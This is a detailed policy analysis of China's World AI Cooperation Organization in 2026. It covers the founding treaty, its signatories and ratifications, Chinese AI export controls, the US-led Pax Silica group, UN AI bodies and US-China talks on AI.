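Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks also covered unreleased models. That month Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Graylin saw three possible explanations: the labs did not know of the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move to closed models.

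A government draft published on 16 October supports the third explanation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop systems that can write malicious software by themselves from falling into the wrong hands. The controls would not cover technology that developers have already published as open source. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

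However, the exceptions are of limited use to a country that wants independence. Under the draft, a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model without a licence through an app, a website or a connection to the company's servers, but the company can switch off this access. Installing a large model on local computers abroad, which the company could not switch off, could require a licence if it involved the transfer of restricted technology, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Small models that run on a phone or similar device would be exempt.

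New open-source releases could qualify for an automatic licence. This might change nothing in practice, but it would give officials a procedure they could later tighten. Much would also depend on how they classify a model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that "core" large models fall under the ban and "important" ones under the restrictions. The ban covers the core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data, so it should not apply to an ordinary chatbot. It is less clear which models fall under the restrictions.

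Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had warned in August against reading Xi's praise of open source as a final decision. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Chinese policy has long called for both development and security without settling which comes first when they conflict. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. The companies were still publishing large models that month, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated the release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open-source model in the world.

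## The founding agreement, from signature to ratification

To join WAICO, a government has to sign the founding treaty and then ratify it. Twenty-nine governments signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

### The signing in Shanghai

Wang Yi signed the agreement for China at a ceremony that António Guterres attended. It makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). For a year, Chinese officials had called the choice of Shanghai tentative, and the treaty made it final. "Independent" means that WAICO is outside the UN, unlike the institution China had talked about in 2023. Guterres's presence gave the ceremony some of the UN's prestige, but the UN did not sign the agreement and has no obligations under it.

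WAICO's stated aims and principles are broad enough that a government could agree to them without changing anything it does at home. The organization is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a slogan that China also uses for the Belt and Road.

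The signatories came from different parts of government. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, and Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, who coordinates economic policy. Kazakhstan's signatory, Zhaslan Madiyev, is a deputy prime minister who also runs a ministry for AI. A photo caption in Brasil de Fato identifies Brazil's representative as Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services. A minister who wants better government software will probably judge the organization by different results than one who wants influence in world politics.

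Chinese and Russian sources disagree about who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, names Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development. The Russian version is almost certainly right, because the government had ordered Shadaev's ministry to sign, according to *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Oreshkin was presumably there as Putin's representative.

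### The founding members

Taken together, the official announcements do not name all the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, names six countries and adds ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, for a total of 28. The missing country is probably China. Sputnik describes the 29 as Russia, China and 27 others, and a reporter listing the countries that had joined China could easily have left the host out of the Asian figure.

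None of these accounts names an African founder. More is known about the Asian founders because *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists RCC members among the signatories.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July. The next day an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, met ministers from Brunei and Togo, the ambassadors of Iran and Sudan, and Vietnam's chargé d'affaires, and watched them sign. The ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The English text calls Dominica's envoy the "Dominican Ambassador", which could also refer to the Dominican Republic. The Chinese version from the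 state broadcaster CCTV, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), makes clear that the country is Dominica, since Chinese has different names for the two.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Twelve countries, or thirteen if Reuters left out China; they include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
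| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

This brings the total to 37. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported, but he did not list them. The 38th signatory does not appear in the announcements of 16, 30 or 31 July.

China evidently counts the countries that signed later in July as founders, so a country did not have to be in Shanghai on 16 July to be one. Eight signatures in the last two days of July suggest a deadline, perhaps for becoming a founder, though neither Fudan nor CCTV mentions one. Some Russian reports in November still gave the original figure of 29.

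About three-quarters of the 37 are in Africa and Asia. The named signatories include no G7 country, but they include nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, all except India. Those nine had signed within eleven months of the group's September 2025 Tianjin declaration on AI, which left out WAICO.

### The terms of the agreement

CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), the fullest official account of the text, lists the subjects the agreement covers, including WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership. Neither it nor the announcements from the foreign ministry and Xinhua specify which organs WAICO will have, how members will vote, who will pay, how a member can leave, or how many ratifications the treaty needs.

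The voting rule will largely determine how much influence smaller members have. According to CCTV, members will respect sovereign equality and settle matters by consultation. That wording would fit one vote per country, or better still consensus, under which any member can block a decision. But it doesn't rule out weighted votes. China has helped found banks with very different arrangements. It holds about a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes depend mostly on capital, whereas the five founders of the BRICS countries' New Development Bank took equal shares.

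Many intergovernmental organizations charge each member a share of the budget, with richer countries paying more. China could instead pay for the building and most of the staff. Poor members would save money, but the secretariat would depend on China.

If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a member leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The member must give twelve months' notice.

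Joining looks easier, since Wang welcomed everyone in June and Guo was still inviting more countries in November. Neither mentioned conditions or said whether founders would have rights that later members lack.

CCTV's report also attributes two assurances to unnamed officials. The first is that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, so members can presumably keep buying American technology and working with Washington. The second is that WAICO will not place "unnecessary" constraints on members' development of AI. That wording allows necessary constraints, and CCTV gives no examples of either kind.

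The way Russia joined is better evidence that the organization cannot give its members orders. Russia's 1995 law on international treaties requires parliament to ratify any agreement that makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on the country. The Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement in November by its own decree, so its lawyers presumably found no such clause. Members may still have smaller duties that are common in such agreements, such as paying contributions or granting immunities to staff.

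### What the organization is supposed to do

CCTV lists three areas of work for WAICO, with capacity building first as the stated priority. WAICO is to pursue it through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The order has changed since July 2025, when Ma Zhaoxu presented WAICO and began with trade, describing a platform to connect supply with demand.

The trading platform has moved to second place. It now comes with support for open-source communities and for "AI+" campaigns adapted to each country, an idea from China's September 2025 initiative. China wants the results to be practical and accessible to ordinary people.

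The third area has changed the most. Ma had included work on common rules and technical standards. CCTV's version keeps the general aim of a fair system of global governance but omits standards. In that version, WAICO would support the UN and help carry out its Sustainable Development Goals and its Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital technology. It would also "explore" cooperation with the UN and regional organizations, which suggests that it had no formal arrangement with them in July.

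This may be a deliberate retreat, or just a summary written to reassure governments that dislike outside rules. The RCC notice points to the second explanation. It lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable (so that products from different suppliers work together) and supporting open source. But it does not quote the treaty, and the list may come from China's earlier proposal.

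If WAICO's functions include setting standards, that could be its most important work, even without any power to compel members. Suppose twenty governments voluntarily adopt the same technical specification for AI in hospitals. A company that already meets it could sell to all twenty, while competitors that don't would have to redesign their products.

### Xi's announcement and promises

Xi announced WAICO's establishment on 17 July, the opening day of WAIC. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations at the four-day conference. Many governments therefore almost certainly sent officials to Shanghai without signing the agreement that week. The city lists the signing as a major outcome of the conference, although it took place the day before the conference opened.

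The announcement came before WAICO legally existed. Guo later recalled Xi's words as *yingyun ersheng*, meaning roughly that the organization had come into being because the times required it. The RCC was already calling the 29 signatories "member states" on 17 July. But CCTV reported after the signing that the agreement had laid the basis for WAICO's "formal establishment", and that China and the other founders would try to get it running as early as possible. On the day of the signing, Xinhua also wrote in English that WAICO "will be" an independent organization.

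Xi also promised training places (5,000, according to Chatham House's article on WAICO and Kimi K3), regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. China can keep these promises whether or not WAICO opens, as it was already training foreign officials in 2024. The weather system could be one of the cheaper things to share if it uses AI forecasting, because a trained weather model can produce a global forecast in minutes on a single accelerator. But warnings only help if they reach the farmers and fishermen at risk, which takes local staff and working phone networks.

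### China's ratification and Russia's acceptance

China ratified first, 113 days after the signing. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published the same day. The decision contains no reservations, so it does not exempt China from any part of the agreement.

At a press briefing three days later, Guo said that ratifying first showed China's sincerity as the country that had proposed WAICO and would host it. He also promised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

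Russia followed on 18 November, when the government published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement. But Russia's consent counts internationally only once its foreign ministry has notified Beijing. Вести's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports an instruction to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, or record-keeper.

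The decree came out as the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, a little over a year after Xi had first promoted WAICO at the same forum. Russia may have chosen the date as a courtesy to the host, but it could equally have been a coincidence. Russia had its own reasons to join. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had already described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

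At least two of the 38 founders had therefore completed their domestic procedures by the end of November, and others may have done so with less publicity. Where the constitution requires a vote in parliament, a government has to translate the text, have its lawyers compare it with national law and find time on the legislative calendar. These steps can easily take a year, so delay by most members does not necessarily mean they are having second thoughts.

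### WAICO's status in early December 2026

As of early December, WAICO has a signed treaty, a host city and a list of priorities, but it is very unlikely to exist yet as a legal body. On 9 November Guo spoke of advancing its "preparation" (*choujian*), the same word Wang had used in June, before anyone had signed, and said China would work towards getting WAICO running as a real entity. Russia's acceptance on 18 November could have brought the treaty into force only if it required no more than two ratifications, which would be unusually few, and China would surely have announced its entry into force.

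Until the treaty enters into force, even China and Russia do not have to carry out most of its terms, and WAICO cannot sign a lease, hire staff or open a bank account in its own name. China could do these things for WAICO through a preparatory office, as it did in Hong Kong for the International Organization for Mediation.

That organization is the closest recent comparison. Its convention took effect about three months after it was signed, whereas China had not yet ratified the WAICO agreement three months after the ceremony in Shanghai. But the mediation convention needed only three ratifications. With the same threshold, WAICO would need one more after Russia's. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank needed ten, from countries that together held at least half of its capital. WAICO would be eight short if it needed ten ratifications and seventeen short if it needed half its founders to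 ratify.

Guo's November statement did not mention a secretary-general, a budget, staff numbers or a date for the first meeting. Members normally choose the secretary-general and agree on the budget at that meeting, though a host government often has a candidate and a draft budget ready long before.

At least one member, Kazakhstan, wants to host the first meeting. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered Astana when he spoke at WAIC on 17 July, according to the western Kazakhstan newspaper Ак Жайык (*Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*, 2026). Kazakhstan has shown an unusually visible interest in the organization. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) linked the country's membership to its plans for AI at home. Meeting in Astana would require China to give up the opening ceremony in Shanghai, but it would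 make WAICO look less like a purely Chinese project.

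## American, UN and bilateral efforts beside the organization

Three weeks before Zhaslan Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, he was in Washington to bring the country into Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. The governments China courted could also turn to the UN, and some could turn to the G20, a forum of large economies.

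### The Pax Silica summit

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), they call a reliable supply chain indispensable to their economic security. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding. A government can therefore join with one signature, whereas many WAICO founders need a vote in parliament. The United States then makes separate agreements with each partner, an arrangement that Bean compares to a hub and spokes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

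The group gained new partners at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. They brought the total to 24, counting the EU as one. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine. The difference is probably Greece, which the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists as an existing member. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

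The United States and 34 other governments also signed a statement on AI at the summit. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits them to very little. They support regulation that encourages innovation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and "intend to work together" on data centres and access to computing power. They also want to advance "trusted AI models", both open and closed, but they do not define "trusted" or promise anyone access to a particular model.

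That omission mattered in June. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should approach AI as an opportunity and not primarily as something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That day, the order against Anthropic still barred citizens of every country represented there except the US from using Fable 5. Helberg did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic, but said the US had been careful in releasing its most advanced models so that its friends would not come under attack.

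A month later, Brookings held an expert discussion and published the remarks without naming the speakers. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The trusted partners idea from Évian could have provided that reassurance, which Pax Silica membership did not.

The American funding was modest: on 1 July the State Department invited applications for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money comes from a fund that Congress created to support the chip industry. (Bean writes of a $50 billion request to Congress, which is probably a mistake.) China's offer in Shanghai was also modest. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that the 5,000 training places Xi promised are spread over five years.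 That is fewer than 30 a year for each founding member.

The American grants are for a shipping system called Pax Pass. Exporters of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals would get digital credentials showing where their goods came from, and customs officers would use the credentials to clear approved cargo faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities are to test the system first. If the trial succeeds, the system will expand to other countries.

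Pax Pass would also help Washington see where chips go, and Bean points out that real-time tracking could help enforce export controls. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a related platform to verify the location, control and authorized use of American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A country that wants more of these chips may welcome such checks, since they address the usual American worry that the chips will end up in China. But the country would be giving another government a detailed view of its trade.

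Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results. Besides Pax Pass, these include a training programme with Stanford University and plans for an industrial park in the Philippines, for which partnerships with companies were not yet final. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap.

### American exports and the G20 statement

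Countries can also buy American AI without joining Pax Silica, through the export programme that Trump created in July 2025. The programme's packages include applications in areas such as health care or farming, and each proposal must name its target countries or regions. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and insurance.

For a country with few engineers, a package like this solves problems that a downloaded model doesn't, because the suppliers deliver a working system. It also makes the country more dependent than a download would, since Washington can block the chips, the updates or the model itself. After June 2026, buyers could no longer treat that risk as theoretical. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the embargo on Anthropic's models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

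Pax Silica may eventually contribute to these exports. In the June statement, the 35 governments agreed to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. Japanese or Korean companies could then supply parts of a package, which would give their governments a commercial reason to promote it.

On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. They agreed on innovation-friendly policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards, and investment in AI's industrial supply chains. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO, and as a better offer.

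But China agreed to the statement too, so it gives a third country little reason to choose between the two governments. Agreement on a heading such as "standards" also doesn't settle whose standards a hospital in Jakarta should follow. The statement is better evidence that the two governments could still negotiate a common text on technology seven weeks after the signing in Shanghai.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

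The UN has the widest membership of any of these efforts but the fewest resources to distribute. Its main AI bodies in 2026 were a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a global dialogue where governments discuss it.

The panel has 40 members. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The panel also concluded that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. A country with free use of every Chinese model could therefore still be disadvantaged if it had little influence over AI's development.

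The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This probably makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the same report, but it gives ministers little guidance on what to do.

The first session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. China had made capacity building WAICO's priority, evidently a good judgment of what governments wanted.

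Washington sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Helberg described Pax Silica to the Financial Times as a way to shape an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact (quoted in Brussels Report, 2026). Helberg objected to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", arguing that it leads countries to duplicate one another's investments. WAICO is supposed to help carry out the compact, so on this point China's new organization is closer to the UN than Washington is.

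China also worked inside the UN system that week. At a summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. The agency had just set up a commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission includes representatives of Microsoft, Anthropic, Kazakhstan and Togo. The two countries both signed the WAICO agreement in July.

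On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, agreed within a year and backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so the next secretary-general will have to pursue it. The General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In July, the participants at Brookings doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on specific issues.

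### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. A planned second round never took place.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but neither side published an agenda. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

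Bessent's goal is easier to agree on than limits on either country's army, but it conflicts with open weights, which criminals can download as easily as anyone else. If Beijing took the goal seriously, it would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing their most dangerous models. The export controls that China drafted in October are a partial step toward this. If it did stop them, developing countries would lose some of the free models that China advertises, because of a negotiation they had no part in.

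Bessent also spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI models and then rolling them out to the world. David Edelman, who took part in the same Brookings conversation as Hass, had heard at a UN conference in Geneva that countries with fewer resources feel they have no part in writing the rules for AI that they are given. Edelman still thought talks between the US and China would stay at the forefront, because the two countries have the most to gain and lose.

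Chips were the other subject in May. Around the time of the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Nvidia had not delivered any by 25 May. China's Fudan University blames the American conditions, which include giving the US government a share of the revenue and routing the chips through the United States for testing. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips.

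Xi was due to visit Washington in September. Hass expected some progress on AI by then, reasoning that the two leaders would not otherwise have raised expectations in Beijing. Xi made the trip, but there is little sign of a result on AI. On 23 October, at the governance forum in Xiong'an, Wang Yi told two Americans, the former banker John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Both visitors praised Xi's trip and hoped that cooperation on AI would follow. Nobody in Xinhua's account mentioned an existing agreement.

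Wang's remark is a little awkward for WAICO, because the organization's other members would have less to decide if Washington and Beijing worked out global standards between them. Wang may have just been polite to American guests, but he and Bessent both spoke as though global rules could start with the United States and China.

China hosted the APEC summit in Shenzhen the following month. APEC was a natural place to try this, because its members include both governments and many of their partners. Six of its 21 members have signed the WAICO agreement and seven belong to Pax Silica. The summit did not bring a truce over technology. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day after the summit opened.

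### How far the memberships overlap

Starr names 28 of the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai on 16 July, and Pakistan is the 29th. The ten African founders were Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. The list shows that the Reuters breakdown left out Nicaragua, not China, which is one of the twelve Asian countries. Including the eight that signed at the end of July, 37 of the 38 founders are known by name.

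Only Kazakhstan appears both among those 37 and among the 24 that had joined Pax Silica by the end of June. The unnamed 38th founder and the 25th Pax Silica signatory could add two more at most. If countries had joined the two groups at random, about four would be in both, so the separation is real. It runs through several older groups:

| Group | Signed the WAICO agreement | In Pax Silica | In neither |
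|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at the Évian summit | Brazil, Kenya | India, South Korea | Egypt |
| BRICS, leaving out Saudi Arabia, whose status is unclear | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa | India, United Arab Emirates | Egypt |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore | Thailand, Timor-Leste |

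But most countries have joined neither group, so the description of a world divided into two blocs fits poorly. The two lists together cover 59 countries. Even if the EU's signature counts for all 27 of its members, 112 of the UN's 193 states are outside both.

Many WAICO founders may also never have had a choice between WAICO and Pax Silica. None of the 24 Pax Silica signatories is African, whereas 13 of the 37 named WAICO founders are, although participants in the Brookings discussion said WAICO had few African members. Pax Silica's members mostly have chip factories, capital or minerals, and Panama has its canal. The group would offer little to a government in Lesotho that wanted training for its civil servants.

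The longer list of countries that signed the AI Opportunity statement is a looser measure of alignment. The State Department published the list on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Kazakhstan also signed the statement, so it has endorsed all three texts. Bahrain signed it but is not one of the 24, which shows that some governments wanted a connection with Washington but did not join the group.

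### The reasons governments gave

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica mainly for industrial reasons. Madiyev said the country wanted to process its own critical minerals instead of only supplying raw materials, and to build data centres, and that it hoped for investment and technology from the United States. WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, can hardly offer American investment, but joining it gives Kazakhstan a seat in that organization, which Pax Silica does not. Joining both looks prudent for a country that lies between Russia and China and sells minerals to the world.

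Indonesia explained its position most directly. Airlangga Hartarto, who signed for the government in Shanghai, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two have different orientations and priorities. A deputy communications minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, called WAICO an integral part of "equitable technology transfer", which suggests that Indonesia expects technology from the organization as well as talks.

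Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said WAICO membership would help promote Russian AI abroad, and noted that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models. This makes Russia a possible competitor to China inside WAICO, though probably a weak one. Starr cites an index of AI capacity from Tortoise Media, a British publisher, which ranks China second in the world and Russia 29th.

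The EU joined Pax Silica in the hope of more secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Two weeks later, an EU official in Geneva called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Commission apparently saw no conflict between working with Helberg on chips and supporting the UN process, to which he wanted an alternative.

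Which group a country has joined is a poor guide to its trade in AI hardware. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement, yet it is the world's fourth-largest net exporter of AI hardware, behind Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Starr cites. Its factories are already part of the supply chains that Pax Silica is meant to secure. The American plans allow for countries outside Pax Silica. Bean reports that the second phase of Pax Pass is to include Indonesia, which has not joined. Indonesian ports could then clear chips through an American system while Indonesian officials take WAICO's courses.

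## Disputes over the organization's purpose and effect

Indonesia's ministers treated WAICO as a source of technology that need not disturb their dealings with Washington. Western critics mostly see it as a rival to the UN or as a publicity exercise. These two criticisms conflict, since an organization that does nothing is unlikely to take work away from the UN. WAICO has not opened, so the evidence on either criticism is mostly what governments have said about it and what China was already doing without it.

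### WAICO and the UN

On 17 July, the day after the signing, a journalist in Beijing asked how WAICO related to the UN's own platforms for governing AI. Lin Jian of the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China had always wanted to govern AI within the UN framework, Xinhua reported. He cited the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity building and China's support for the Global Digital Compact. Lin did not explain how the two organizations would divide their work or whether WAICO would report to the UN.

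Wang Yi told Guterres the same day that WAICO had three purposes: to make AI development benefit people, to help the Global South keep up, and to support the UN's "primary role" in AI. Guterres praised the initiative and offered it the UN's support, according to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that account, so it may overstate his enthusiasm. But Guterres attended the signing, which he would probably have avoided if he thought China was trying to sideline the UN.

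There is a good practical case for his position. Guterres had proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 20 UN members had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. WAICO's programme includes much of the same work. The UN has little to spend, while China has trainers, models and money. If WAICO paid for courses at the UN network's centres, a civil servant in Lusaka would get the training sooner and have little reason to care which organization arranged it.

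Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, worries about what civil servants would learn through WAICO. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Caster argues that China needs WAICO only as a place where governments get used to Chinese ideas about AI. Those governments can then promote the ideas in forums that matter more, so WAICO need not replace any UN body. An official might take a course in Shanghai, draft a law at home along the lines taught there, and later defend the same approach at the International Telecommunication Union. Training, technical standards and research networks can all work in this way without WAICO giving orders.

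Governments make the decisions in a multilateral forum, while companies, engineers and campaigners also take part in a "multistakeholder" one, such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum. China supports the UN, but according to Caster it prefers the parts where governments are in charge. It combines this with "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the digital world within its borders, which in practice means deferring to governments that censor. Campaigners have less chance to object to such a government's AI policy if only its ministers take part.

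Only states signed the WAICO agreement. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights with developing countries' concern for balancing individual and public interests. It argues that every sovereign state should choose its own way of governing AI, with no single template. A democracy might like that principle too, because it protects small countries from rules written by the EU or the United States, but it also protects governments that use AI to watch their critics.

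Lin's answer on 17 July is also relevant to Caster's point about standards. Lin said China wanted to work with others to align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Chinese state television had left standards out of its summary of the agreement, but Lin's wording suggests China had not given them up.

There is much less evidence that WAICO will change how its members act at the UN. China's 2024 resolution had 143 co-sponsors, so a large majority of countries agreed with China on capacity building before WAICO existed. If the founders vote together next year, they may be voting as they would have anyway. It would be stronger evidence if a government changed its position after joining, for example on whether campaign groups may speak at a meeting about AI.

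Caster calls Serbia's signature a wake-up call for Europe. But Serbia is an EU candidate and would have to apply the EU's AI Act if it joined, so it has a strong reason not to copy Chinese rules that conflict with European ones. Caster concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

After visiting Shanghai in July, Graylin thought both readings were partly right. In his view, China intended WAICO as a competitor, but in substance it complemented the UN. He concluded that other governments should take part, perhaps as observers, and try to connect WAICO's programmes to the proposed UN fund. If they stayed away, China would be largely alone in training and equipping poor countries.

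That seems sensible, although the overlap Graylin found could lead to duplication as easily as to cooperation. The Qiushi essay argues that too many AI governance platforms operate in parallel and that the UN has struggled to coordinate them. It then recommends relying on the UN and WAICO, without explaining how a new platform would make coordination easier. China could answer much of the criticism with a formal agreement between WAICO and the UN. There is a precedent for at least a modest link, since the General Assembly made the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank an observer in 2018.

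### Whether WAICO adds anything to what China already does

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS describes WAICO in its collection as mostly a "container" for AI work that China already does with individual countries, especially in the Global South. She thinks many commentators are mistaken to start by treating it as a body for setting norms. She finds its vagueness typical of recent Chinese initiatives and thinks it remains to be seen whether projects will follow.

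Experts at a Brookings dialogue on 23 July were harsher. According to Tanner and colleagues, speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. One suggestion was that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models, which does not require an organization, than through its diplomatic promises.

China rejects this description. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the party newspaper Guangming Daily, argues that China did not set up the organization for show. It adds that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was working to get WAICO running.

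Xi's pledges are the most likely to add something new. He promised 5,000 training places, or 1,000 a year. China's 2024 plan promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. If about forty people attended each one, the new places would fill about 25 a year, a real increase. But China's aid agency has long run seminars for foreign officials, and if the ministries count those towards the total, the increase could be small. Xi also promised the places to developing countries in general, not only to WAICO members.

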